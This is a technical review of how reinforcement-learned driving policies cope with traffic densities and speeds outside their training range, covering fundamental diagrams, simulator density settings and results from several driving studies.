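# Training ranges for traffic density and speed, and how well learned driving policies generalise beyond them

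## What a training range is, and how density and speed are measured

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a vehicle observes into driving actions such as braking or changing lane. Researchers mostly train these policies in simulators, because the training works by trial and error. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, write that it takes tens of thousands of attempts, more than real vehicles on real roads could withstand. The simulator's designer sets limits on the traffic it generates, for example a lowest and a highest density, and the policy practises only within them. Those limits are the training range. Traffic on real roads goes beyond them, so it matters how a policy behaves when traffic is denser, sparser, faster or slower than in training.

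### One motorway, many episodes

Zwetsloot (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, used the motorway task in highway-env, a free library of simple driving simulations. The version used has three lanes and seven vehicles per lane by default. At each step, the policy receives the speeds and relative positions of the vehicles and chooses whether the vehicle it controls, called the ego vehicle, should speed up, slow down, change lane or do nothing. Driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane increase the reward, and a collision reduces it. An episode is one run, which ends at a time limit or a crash, and the return is the total reward collected during it. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy over successive episodes to increase the return.

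The context is the set of motorway properties that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as the number of lanes or the speed limit. Under domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new context at random for each training episode. In one of Zwetsloot's set-ups, it drew the number of vehicles per lane uniformly from 6 to 9, and in another it drew only from 8 and 9. The tests covered 5 to 10 vehicles per lane.

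Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal version, the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The contextual version adds a context $c$, which can influence everything except the set of actions, and a distribution $p(c)$ from which the simulator draws it. If $R(\pi,c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, training tries to maximise

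$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi,c)\big].$$

For Zwetsloot's first set-up this is a plain average of four numbers:

$$J(\pi)=\tfrac14\big[R(\pi,6)+R(\pi,7)+R(\pi,8)+R(\pi,9)\big].$$

The objective has no terms for 5 or 10 vehicles per lane. The training range is the support of $p(c)$, the set of values the distribution can produce, and any context outside it has weight zero. Two policies that drive identically with 6 to 9 vehicles per lane therefore get the same score, even if one drives better with 10. If a policy does well at 10, it is because of how the network happens to generalise from what it learned at 9.

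Even within the training range, the average $J$ can rise while the policy gets worse in dense traffic, for example when a change gains four points at 6 vehicles and loses three at 9. Return is also an imperfect measure of safety. Zwetsloot noticed that the reward from reckless speed before a collision could occasionally make up for the reward lost by crashing early.

The two limits also don't show how often each value came up. Lin and colleagues drew the maximum speed of each surrounding vehicle from a bell curve between 7.33 and 9.33 m/s, with a standard deviation of a sixth of that width. About 68% of the draws then fall in the middle third of the interval, compared with 33% under a uniform distribution. Because they drew a new value for every vehicle, the average maximum speed of sixteen independent vehicles would have a standard deviation of only about 0.08 m/s from one episode to the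 next. The policy therefore trains on a mixture of slightly faster and slightly slower drivers in every episode, and almost never on a road where everyone is slow.

Whether the policy observes the context is a separate choice. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same framework with a hidden context and separate distributions for training and evaluation. Density is usually hidden, because the ego vehicle observes its neighbours and the policy can infer density only from their spacing.

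A policy interpolates when it is tested on unseen contexts inside the training range and extrapolates when the contexts are outside it. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a test with several parameters can mix the two, by staying within the training range of one parameter and going outside that of another. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly. They think it needs prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation during use, though they expect extrapolation to get easier as the training range widens.

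They also describe an intermediate case, combinatorial interpolation. Suppose a designer trains a policy at densities from 5 to 30 vehicles per kilometre with the speed limit fixed at 100 km/h, and at speed limits from 60 to 120 km/h with the density fixed at 10. A test at 30 vehicles per kilometre and 60 km/h combines two values that each appeared in training, but never together. This case is easy to overlook in traffic because density and average speed are linked. If a simulator varies only the number of vehicles, sparse traffic is always fast and dense traffic always slow. A sparse, slow road, as in fog, is then new to the policy even though its density and speed are both within the training ranges.

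### Density, flow and speed

Density $k$ is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane, flow $q$ is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour, and $v$ is the average speed of the vehicles on the stretch. They obey

$$q=kv.$$

If traffic has a density of $k$ vehicles per kilometre and moves at $v$ km/h, the vehicles that will pass a roadside post in the next hour are those now within $v$ kilometres upstream of it. There are $kv$ of them, so 15 vehicles per kilometre at 100 km/h give a flow of 1,500 vehicles per hour.

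Drivers slow down when the gaps shrink, so on a given road the density largely determines the speed. The curve that relates flow to density is the road's fundamental diagram. Its simplest form is a triangle:

$$q(k)=\begin{cases}v_0\,k & \text{if } k\le k_c\\[2pt] w\,(k_j-k) & \text{if } k\ge k_c\end{cases}$$

Here $v_0$ is the free-flow speed, at which vehicles travel when other traffic doesn't slow them. The flow reaches its maximum, the capacity $v_0k_c$, at the critical density $k_c$. Above $k_c$, each added vehicle slows the others enough to reduce the flow, until traffic stops at the jam density $k_j$. The slope $w$ is the speed at which a disturbance travels backwards through congested traffic.

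The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how a simulated driver accelerates, produces a diagram of this kind from the behaviour of single vehicles. In the version that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, use, the acceleration is

$$\dot v=a\,\big(1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\big),\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

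Here, $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The other symbols are settings: the desired speed $v_0$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable braking rate $b$, the gap at standstill $s_0$, the time gap $T$ kept when following, and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4. The first two terms in the bracket make the driver accelerate on an empty road, and this acceleration shrinks as the speed approaches $v_0$. The last term makes the driver brake when the gap gets small compared with the desired gap $s^*$, which grows with speed and with the rate of approach.

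In steady traffic the acceleration and $\Delta v$ are zero. Treiber and colleagues show that when $\delta$ becomes very large the speed is then the smaller of $v_0$ and $(s-s_0)/T$. The gap is the spacing $1/k$ minus the vehicle length $l$, and a line of algebra turns this into the triangle, with

$$k_c=\frac{1}{v_0T+s_0+l},\qquad k_j=\frac{1}{s_0+l}.$$

Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) list typical settings in *Flow*, a framework for training policies in simulated traffic: $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $T$ = 1 s and $s_0$ = 2 m, with vehicles 5 m long. These give a critical density of 27 vehicles per kilometre, a jam density of 143 and a capacity of about 2,900 vehicles per hour. The triangle is an idealisation. With the usual $\delta$ of 4, its tip is rounded, and the same settings give a maximum flow of about 2,450 vehicles per hour, at 37 vehicles per kilometre. For real traffic, Treiber and colleagues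 cite a capacity drop of typically around 20% once traffic breaks down, so near the tip the flow depends on what happened earlier as well as on the density.

Whether a given density is free-flowing or congested depends on the driver settings. If $T$ rises from 1 s to 1.5 s, the critical density of the triangle falls from 27 to 19 vehicles per kilometre, so 22 vehicles per kilometre is free-flowing traffic in one simulator and congestion in another. Flow is also ambiguous, because each value below capacity occurs at two densities. With $T$ = 1 s, a flow of 1,500 vehicles per hour can mean 14 vehicles per kilometre at 108 km/h or 83 vehicles per kilometre at 18 km/h. "Speed" can refer either to the desired speed $v_0$ or a speed limit, which the designer sets, or to the average speed $v$, which results from that input and the density. A designer who holds the speed limit constant and varies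 the density therefore also varies the average speed.

The corner at the critical density also limits how far a designer can extend a single training condition. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the environment as changing linearly around one training context, and uses this to generate artificial experience for neighbouring contexts. The experiments use environments that respond in a regular way to the context. Traffic does so on either side of the corner, but a linear approximation made in free flow does not capture the fact that adding vehicles will at some point slow everyone down.

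### What simulators call density

Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGDrive, a simulator that assembles random road maps, in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. They define its traffic density as the number of vehicles per lane per 10 metres, so the default of 0.1 means 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and a setting of 0.4 means 40. These densities are nominal because the setting only determines how many vehicles the simulator scatters over the whole map at the start.

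MetaDrive, a simulator that grew out of PGDrive, also has a traffic density setting. *Environments*, a page of its documentation, states that there is no obvious relation between this setting and the number of vehicles. On the page's ten sample maps, however, the average was 8.0 vehicles at 0.1 and 43.4 at 0.5, which is close to proportional. The larger problem is that the setting does not determine how traffic behaves during an episode. In the default mode, vehicles stand still until the ego vehicle comes near and disappear when they reach their destinations. Vehicles that are standing still therefore add to the density but not to the flow, and the density falls as the episode goes on. In another mode, the simulator puts vehicles that have arrived back on the road, so the same setting produces different traffic.

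Wu and colleagues placed 22 vehicles on a circular single-lane track and varied the density by sampling the track's length from 220 to 270 m, which gives densities from 100 down to 81 vehicles per kilometre. No vehicle can enter or leave the ring, so the density here stays fixed within an episode, as the definition of a context requires. On a 260 m ring the average gap is 6.8 m, and the formula $(s-s_0)/T$ gives 4.82 m/s, which matches the speed Wu and colleagues report for smooth traffic on that ring.

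The table puts both simulators on one scale. Its speeds come from the triangular diagram with Wu and colleagues' driver settings, whereas PGDrive's vehicles have varying target speeds.

| Setting | Vehicles per km of lane | Average gap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGDrive, 0.1 | 10 | 95 m | 30 m/s |
| PGDrive, 0.4 | 40 | 20 m | 18 m/s |
| Flow, 270 m ring | 81 | 7.3 m | 5.3 m/s |
| Flow, 220 m ring | 100 | 5.0 m | 3.0 m/s |

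Li and colleagues trained a policy in PGDrive on density settings from 0 to 0.4, or up to 40 vehicles per kilometre. Flow's training range begins at 81 vehicles per kilometre, so the two ranges do not overlap. Both groups report good results somewhat outside their own ranges. Flow's ring-road policy was trained only in congestion, however, so its success is evidence about slightly lighter or heavier congestion and not about an open motorway.

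Lin and colleagues used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and set the inflow, which is the number of vehicles generated per second at the start of the lane. An inflow of 0.14 means 504 vehicles per hour, and converting it to a density requires the speed. Their published figures are inconsistent. They report about 11 vehicles per kilometre for 0.14 per second on a motorway and about 16 for 0.56 per second at a merge. By $q=kv$, the traffic would have to move at 12.7 and 35 m/s, but the default maximum speed they list for the surrounding vehicles is 8.33 m/s. At that speed, the densities would be 17 and 67 vehicles per kilometre. Vehicles that had no room to enter might account for part of the difference. A lane cannot take in more vehicles than its capacity allows, so above that point a higher inflow setting need not mean denser traffic.

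In highway-env the designer sets two numbers, a vehicle count and a "density" that, in Zwetsloot's description, controls how the vehicles cluster around the ego vehicle. Neither can be converted to vehicles per kilometre without knowing the length of road the vehicles occupy. Nine vehicles in a lane amount to 45 per kilometre if they occupy 200 m, but 4.5 per kilometre if they are spread over two kilometres. Zwetsloot's range of 6 to 9 is therefore clear within highway-env but cannot be compared with a range from any other simulator. Researchers can easily fix this by counting the vehicles on a known stretch of road while the simulation runs, and reporting the measured density and average speed beside the setting.

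### Two kinds of driving policy

The experiments also differ in what the policy is for. Most train it to get one vehicle safely through traffic. Wu and colleagues call this isolated autonomy, in which automated vehicles are so few that they hardly affect the traffic around them. They study mixed autonomy, in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers and influence how traffic flows. Human drivers on a crowded ring produce stop-and-go waves without any outside cause, and the one automated vehicle among the 22 is trained to smooth them out. Its reward is the average speed of all the vehicles, minus a penalty for harsh acceleration.

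"Robust" therefore refers to two different findings. For a policy that drives one car, it means that failures stay rare at densities outside the training range, though definitions of failure vary. Li and colleagues count an episode as a success when the vehicle reaches its destination, and Lin and colleagues when it ends without a collision, so a car that drives too cautiously to arrive fails by the first definition but could pass by the second. For a smoothing policy, "robust" means that the average speed of all vehicles stays near the best attainable at each density. Wu and colleagues compare this average with two reference curves, an upper one for perfectly even traffic and a lower one for traffic with stop-and-go waves. A policy can be robust in one sense but not the other, since a car that brakes early and often may avoid every collision and still cause a jam behind it. Lin and colleagues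 partly address both, because their merging policy's reward includes a penalty when the vehicle behind has to brake, although their success rate counts only collisions.

The average speed of the traffic also has a different role in the two cases. For the single car, it is part of the environment, so it makes sense to ask which speeds the training should include. On the ring, the designer sets the density, and Wu and colleagues judge the policy by the traffic speed that results.

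## Why a change in density or speed degrades a driving policy

If a policy trained at 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane drives in traffic with 40, the average gap shrinks from 95 m to 20 m, the surrounding vehicles drive more slowly, and lane changes that were easy now depend on whether another driver makes room. The policy can fail for several unrelated reasons, and a wider training range helps with some of them much more than others.

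### Inputs outside the trained values

A neural network computes its action from numbers, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and training adjusts the network only for values that occur during training. Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0, wx+b)$ for an input $x$, where training sets $w$ and $b$. Suppose one unit has a positive output only at speeds over 20 m/s, and no vehicle in training exceeds 15 m/s. The unit then outputs zero throughout training, so training does not correct its weights, which stay near their random initial values. At 25 m/s, the unit's output becomes positive and adds an arbitrary amount to the braking command.

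Well-trained units can also cause errors outside the training range. A network built from them computes a function made of straight pieces, which continues in a straight line beyond its last bend, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 7.1 m to stop from 10 m/s and 16.1 m from 15 m/s. The line through those two points gives 33.9 m at 25 m/s, but the true distance is 44.6 m, so a policy that followed the line would start braking almost 11 m too late.

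In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the policy receives a top-down image in which pixel values encode speed. It trained on urban traffic, but some tests included vehicles driving at up to 90 km/h, which produced pixel values that had never occurred in training.

Denser traffic changes the inputs too, though how much depends on their format. If a policy receives only the distances and speeds of a few nearest vehicles, the number of inputs stays the same and the distances get shorter. Each distance may well have occurred in training, but the combination is often new, for example a short gap in front, behind and on both sides at once.

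### Situations that training seldom produced

A situation can lie inside the training range and still be too rare to learn from. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to turn left across oncoming traffic over 3,000 episodes. If a stopped queue blocked the exit in one episode out of 500, the policy would meet the queue only about six times during training.

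More repetitions at the same rate would not help much, because such a rare queue barely affects the average return. A policy that always drove 10% below the maximum speed, so as to be ready for the queue, would lose about 3 points in every full episode. A faster policy that hits the queue loses at most 31 points, from 30 steps of lost reward and the penalty, which averages 0.06 points per episode over 500 episodes. Training would therefore strongly favour the faster policy. If a queue appeared in every second episode, the same fast policy would lose up to about 15 points per episode on average, and the slower policy would have the higher return.

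The policy also affects how often it encounters short gaps. As it gets better at keeping its distance in light traffic, it drives close behind another car less often. In dense traffic it can no longer avoid being close, and it has had little training at that distance.

### The same observation, a different best action

A policy can choose the wrong action even when its inputs are familiar. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and wants to change lane, and a car in the other lane is 15 m behind and approaching at 25 m/s. If that driver reacts within half a second and brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by 2.5 m before the car brakes and 6.25 m while it brakes, so the lane change works. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the total is 16.25 m and the cars collide. The ego vehicle observes the same thing in both cases when it decides. A policy trained among drivers who react quickly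 has learned to change lane in this situation, which is the wrong action when drivers react slowly.

Density can cause the same problem when the observation is incomplete. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy a top-down image of its surroundings, the ego vehicle's speed and controls, and about 30 m of the planned route. The listed inputs do not include other vehicles' speeds, and in a single image a car waiting in a queue looks the same as a moving one. In light traffic the car ahead is usually moving and the policy is right to follow it, but in heavy traffic that car may well be standing still.

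Training on both kinds of traffic solves this only if the policy can distinguish them, for example from several successive images. Otherwise, the best it can learn is a compromise, such as always approaching slowly.

### Small errors over a long drive

If unfamiliar traffic makes a policy accelerate 0.2 m/s² too hard, a passenger would hardly notice, but after ten seconds without correction the car is 10 m too far forward. That is about a tenth of the average gap between vehicles at 10 vehicles per kilometre, and half the average gap at 40.

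The direction of a policy's errors matters as much as their size, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a policy that misjudges a new density is likely to err the same way at step after step. Fan and colleagues trained an adversary, a second network that slightly falsifies what the driving policy observes in order to cause collisions. In one episode recorded step by step, the four policies used for comparison all collided around steps 15 to 20, while crossing the intersection. The individual falsifications had often had no immediate effect, but together they moved the car into a position from which it crashed. Random noise of the same size also changed the policies' actions, but Fan and colleagues thought that it might not have severe consequences. The persistent bias that a new density is likely to cause resembles the attack more than the noise, although it is not designed to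 cause collisions.

Once an error has moved the car into an unusual state, the policy may also make more errors. Huang and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of imitation learning, where a policy trained to copy recorded drivers fails to recover from states missing from the recordings. Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes, but only in the traffic it trained in.

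Because a drive has many steps, a small increase in the risk of failure at each step can greatly reduce the success rate. A policy with a 0.1% chance of failure at each of 500 steps completes 61% of its drives, but only 37% if that chance doubles to 0.2%.

### Speed and the distance needed to stop

A car with speed $v$ and constant deceleration $b$ stops after

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance. Density has no comparable effect, because doubling the number of vehicles on a road only halves their average spacing. Vehicles in congested traffic also move more slowly, which partly compensates for the smaller gaps. A driver following a moving car doesn't need a gap as long as the whole stopping distance. If both cars can brake equally hard, the gap only has to cover the follower's reaction time, so it grows linearly with speed, as in the $s_0+vT$ term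 of the Intelligent Driver Model. The quadratic growth matters in full when the obstacle is stationary, such as a broken-down car or the end of a queue.

The table uses a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The last column adds a half-second delay before the brakes act.

| Speed | Stopping distance | With a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 9 m |
| 60 km/h | 20 m | 28 m |
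| 90 km/h | 45 m | 57 m |
| 120 km/h | 79 m | 96 m |

Now suppose the car's sensor detects obstacles up to 50 m away. At 120 km/h the car needs 79 m to stop, so if a stationary obstacle appears at the edge of the sensor's range and the car brakes at once, it still hits the obstacle at about 73 km/h. No policy can stop the car in time from that speed, however many training episodes it had at 120 km/h. Steering around the obstacle may work if the next lane is free. Otherwise the policy can avoid a collision only by driving more slowly beforehand. The highest speed from which the car can stop within 50 m is 95 km/h, or 83 km/h with the half-second delay. Training at high speeds could teach a policy to stay below that limit, provided the reward doesn't favour driving faster.

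The policy in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* has a forward view of 96 m, which is enough for a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h to stop for a stationary obstacle. Two vehicles heading towards each other at 90 km/h each would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds. They need a combined 89 m to stop, which leaves a little over a tenth of a second to react. At 50 km/h each, they would have about two and a half seconds to react.

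The sideways acceleration in a curve also grows with the square of the speed. It equals $v^2$ divided by the curve's radius, so a steering angle that is comfortable at 50 km/h produces more than three times the sideways acceleration at 90 km/h. A policy trained only on urban roads has to turn the wheel less on a motorway, but its training included no examples of steering at that speed.

Higher speed does not always defeat a policy. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) reports that a racing policy trained at a low speed setting, 20, ran without retraining at 120, the hardware's maximum. Its average lap was 34.6% faster than at the training speed, and the variance of its lap times was 91% lower. Although the setting rose sixfold, the car drove only about one and a half times as fast, since its laps took about a third less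 time. Lap times also measure how well a policy controls the car, not how it reacts to a queue or a merging driver.

Neither of these 2026 tests isolates the effect of speed in road traffic. The 90 km/h tests also used other parts of the map, with types of road that were absent from training, so a failure there could come from the speed, the road or both. A cleaner test would keep the roads and the number of vehicles fixed and raise only the speed limit. Even then, the surrounding drivers would keep longer gaps, so the traffic would change somewhat.

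### Tests in denser traffic

Huang and colleagues tested density more directly. They trained their policies in one town of CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics, among 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. They then tested the policies on ten routes in the same town with 0, 20 and 40 vehicles. They trained each policy with three random seeds, which gave 30 trials per density. Their own method, DriveVLM-RL, uses models that process images and text to assess how dangerous a scene looks during training, and includes that assessment in the reward. They compared it with VLM-RL, an earlier version of the idea, and ChatScene-PPO, which learned from a hand-written reward for smooth driving.

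| Policy | Success with 0 / 20 / 40 vehicles | Collisions per trial with 0 / 20 / 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.70 / 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.20 / 0.30 |
| VLM-RL | 0.77 / 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.50 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.90 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.80 |

Compared with 20 vehicles, all three policies did worse with 40 and better with none, although their training included neither crowded nor empty roads. Unfamiliar traffic evidently does not harm performance in itself, at least when it is also easier.

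This makes the drop at 40 vehicles hard to interpret. Write $R(20,40)$ for the success rate of a policy trained with 20 vehicles and tested with 40. Then

$$R(20,20)-R(20,40)=\underbrace{R(20,20)-R(40,40)}_{\text{harder traffic}}+\underbrace{R(40,40)-R(20,40)}_{\text{wrong training range}}.$$

Only the second difference results from the training range. Measuring it requires a policy trained with 40 vehicles, which Huang and colleagues do not report, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. DriveVLM-RL fails on 30% of the trials even without traffic, and adding 20 vehicles lowers its success rate from 0.70 to 0.57, a factor of 0.81. If another 20 vehicles lowered it by the same factor, the success rate would be about 0.46, or fourteen successes in 30 trials. The actual rate was 0.33, or ten successes. This shortfall is consistent with unfamiliarity making the policy worse, but a difference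 of four trials could easily be chance.

The policies also compare differently on success rate and collisions. Huang and colleagues write that DriveVLM-RL degraded most gracefully, which is true for collisions, but its success rate fell by 24 percentage points between 20 and 40 vehicles, more than that of either other policy. Trials that ended without success or a collision account for 14 of those points. The simulator also ends a trial when the car has moved at less than 1 km/h for over 90 seconds or strayed more than 3 m from the centre of its lane. DriveVLM-RL's average speed fell from 14.5 to 10.7 km/h, which would fit a car that gets stuck in heavy traffic. VLM-RL had a fairly small loss of success but five times as many collisions, an increase that the success rate alone would not show.

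Fan and colleagues tested driving policies at two traffic densities, combined with attacks of three sizes. Their SUMO simulation adds a new vehicle each second with a probability of 0.03 or 0.07, and the adversary can shift each observed value by at most 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. None of the policies did noticeably worse in the denser traffic when the attack limit was 0.01, but three policies trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) did when it was 0.03. IGCARL, which Fan and colleagues trained against their adversary, remained fairly stable at both densities, as did DARRL, an older method that also trains against attacks.

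One explanation for this pattern is that safe turns depend on spare distance. If the next oncoming car is far away, a policy can turn safely even when its observation of that car's position is wrong, and with accurate observations it can turn safely in a smaller gap. Denser traffic and false observations each reduce the spare distance, and collisions begin when none is left.

This result should be interpreted cautiously, though. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.07 correspond to 108 and 252 vehicles per hour. If those vehicles share one lane and drive close to the maximum of 54 km/h, the densities are about 2 and 5 vehicles per kilometre, which are both light traffic. The comparison has no condition without an attack, so "density alone" here means density with a weak attack. Fan and colleagues also report that the success rate of FNI, a method designed for safety, fell from around 80% to below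 10% in the denser traffic as the attack grew. But at the training density it fell from 50% to 7% when the attack grew from 0.03 to 0.05, so an attack can cause a similar drop without any change in the traffic.

It is also unclear how far the two test densities were from the training range. Fan and colleagues give the training probability as 0.5, or 1,800 vehicles per hour, in both their text and their list of settings. If that is correct, both tests had far less traffic than training did, and the denser test was closer to the training conditions. If it is a misprint for 0.05, one test was 40% below the training value and the other 40% above it.

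Good results at several densities do not show that a policy can cope with unfamiliar traffic if it was trained on the same scenarios. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) reports very high success rates under different traffic densities in merging and at intersections, but it used these scenarios for both training and testing. Its result is therefore evidence that the training method works for several tasks.

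### A study in which density made little difference

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, found that density had almost no effect. They trained policies on five road layouts in MetaDrive, each with a fixed number of vehicles, and tested them with fewer and more vehicles. They counted a vehicle as successful if it reached its destination.

| Layout | Vehicles: fewer / training / more | Success rate |
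|---|---|---|
| Merging | 10 / 15 / 20 | 0.997 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Intersection | 20 / 30 / 40 | 0.955 / 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Roundabout | 20 / 30 / 40 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Bottleneck | 20 / 25 / 30 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.978 |
| Tollgate | 30 / 40 / 45 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that density does not affect the success rate. However, the failure rate roughly doubled in the densest test in four of the five layouts, for instance from 3% to 6% at the intersection. These differences are within the spread between runs, so they may be due to chance. The results still differ greatly from those of DriveVLM-RL, and several features of the study could explain why.

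The most obvious is the safety rule. Each vehicle's policy has two levels. The upper level picks a skill, such as yielding, speeding up or changing lane, and the lower level calculates the steering and acceleration, subject to a control barrier function. This is a quantity $h$ that is positive while the vehicle is safe. For two vehicles with a gap $s$ between them, it is essentially

$$h=s-r(v),$$

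where $r(v)$ is a required distance that grows with the ego vehicle's speed. In its simplest form, the rule permits only actions for which

$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

with a positive constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second and the vehicle has 10 m to spare, the spare distance may shrink by at most 5 m per second. With 2 m to spare it may shrink by at most 1 m per second, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. The vehicle applies the rule at every step to every neighbour within range of its sensor. More traffic means more such conditions, but each one is the same as before, and the policy doesn't have to learn from rare near-collisions that short gaps are dangerous. The rule also keeps small errors from accumulating, because it starts from the current gap each time.

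Ahmad and colleagues' ablations, which removed or replaced parts of the system, support this explanation. When they replaced the lower level with a controller that had no barrier functions, the success rate was 0.14 at the intersection and 0 everywhere else. When they kept the barrier functions but let the vehicles choose their skills at random, the success rate was still between 0.65 and 0.94. Learning also matters, because barrier functions with fixed, badly chosen settings reduced the success rate to 0.52 in merging and 0 on the other layouts. These experiments show that the barrier functions prevent collisions, but they all used the default number of vehicles, so it is an inference that the barrier functions also explain why density made so little difference.

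The test was also milder, because the number of vehicles differed from the training value by 12 to 33%, whereas Huang and colleagues doubled it. DriveVLM-RL might also have looked stable with 25 vehicles.

Another difference is that every vehicle in Ahmad and colleagues' simulation uses the same policy, so adding vehicles doesn't add unfamiliar driving behaviour. Two vehicles competing for a gap follow the same distance rule and have both been trained to cooperate. This largely removes the problem of a familiar observation calling for a different action than it did in training. The problem could return if human drivers with other habits joined the traffic, which is a known difficulty with policies trained only among copies of themselves. The simulation also leaves each vehicle that has crashed or arrived on the road for two seconds, so vehicles constantly meet stationary obstacles in training,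 whereas such obstacles are rare in many other simulators.

Researchers could test how much each feature contributes by running the same simulation once with twice as many vehicles, and once with the original number but half of them driven by simulated humans. If the success rate stayed near 0.99 in both tests, the barrier functions would be the best explanation.

Their protection would not automatically extend to higher speeds. Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle with nothing to spare, so that $h=0$, and brakes at its maximum rate $b$. The gap shrinks at speed $v$ while the required distance shrinks at $b\,r'(v)$, so the rule can hold only if $r'(v)\ge v/b$. If this is to be true at every speed from zero upwards, then

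$$r(v)\ge\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is the stopping distance again. Ahmad and colleagues specify only that $r(v)$ increases with speed. A function that increases too slowly could work well at the speeds of a roundabout and leave a car on a motorway with no permitted action that is strong enough. With a 50 m sensor, moreover, the rule would first apply to a stationary obstacle when the car was already too close to stop from 120 km/h.

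## Choosing which traffic conditions to vary

A designer can make training traffic more varied by drawing a new number of vehicles or a new speed limit for each episode. Alternatively, the designer can keep those settings fixed and vary how the surrounding drivers behave, such as how fast they want to drive and how closely they follow. This also changes density and speed, but less predictably.

### Setting the traffic or setting the drivers

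If 504 vehicles per hour enter a lane, the density $k=q/v$ is 15 vehicles per kilometre when they all drive at 9.33 m/s and 19 when they all drive at 7.33 m/s. The time gap $T$ affects how much traffic the road can carry. For 5 m vehicles with a maximum speed of 8.33 m/s and a standstill gap of 2 m, the triangular fundamental diagram gives a capacity of about 2,690 vehicles per hour with a time gap of 0.5 s, and 1,540 with a gap of 1.5 s. An inflow of 2,000 vehicles per hour would therefore flow freely with the 0.5 s gap but cause a queue with the 1.5 s gap.

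Setting the density directly is simpler. The simulator in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* sets a density for each scenario and can change it during a run to model different levels of congestion. A designer who measures the resulting density can easily compare it with traffic counts from real roads. But each simulated driver still reacts to a given gap in the same way, so the policy doesn't learn to allow for drivers who brake late.

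In real traffic, density and behaviour also affect each other. *Behavioral Heterogeneity as Quantum-Inspired Representation* (2026), which models differences between drivers, notes that a driver may react more sharply in dense traffic at the same headway and relative speed. Neither an Intelligent Driver Model with constant settings nor a simulator that draws driver settings independently of density captures this effect. A designer could include it by making the settings depend on density.

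### Randomised drivers at a constant inflow

Lin and colleagues kept the inflow constant during training and gave every surrounding vehicle its own driver settings at the start of each episode. Five of the settings belong to the Intelligent Driver Model and two to SUMO's lane-changing model.

| Setting | Default | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration exponent $\delta$ | 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Time gap $T$ | 1 s | 0.5 to 1.5 s |
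| Maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² |
| Maximum deceleration | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 to 5.5 m/s² |
| Maximum speed | 8.33 m/s | 7.33 to 9.33 m/s |
| Eagerness to change lane for speed | 1 | 0 to 100 |
| Lane-change assertiveness | 1 | 1 to 5 |

They drew the other settings the same way as the maximum speed, from a normal distribution centred on the middle of each setting's interval, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the interval's width. This puts 99.73% of draws inside the interval, and they give no rule for cutting off the rest.

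For the first five settings, the mean equals the default, so randomisation only adds variety. The defaults for the two lane-changing settings are at or near the bottom of the interval, so randomisation also raises the mean. Average eagerness to change lane rises from 1 to 50, so the policy trains among drivers who are, on average, much keener to change lane.

In the merging task, the policy controls only the acceleration of a car joining a main road, from 100 m before the merging point to 100 m after it. In the motorway task, the policy also decides when to change lane, on a straight two-lane road 1,000 m long. Lin and colleagues trained three policies for each task. One was trained in plain traffic, where every driver has the default settings, and one in randomised traffic. The third was trained in high-fidelity traffic from the LimSim simulator, where each car within 50 m of the ego vehicle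 plans a five-second trajectory twice a second. They tested each policy for 1,000 episodes in all three kinds of traffic. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the training traffic in the order plain / high-fidelity / randomised.

| Test traffic | Merging | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
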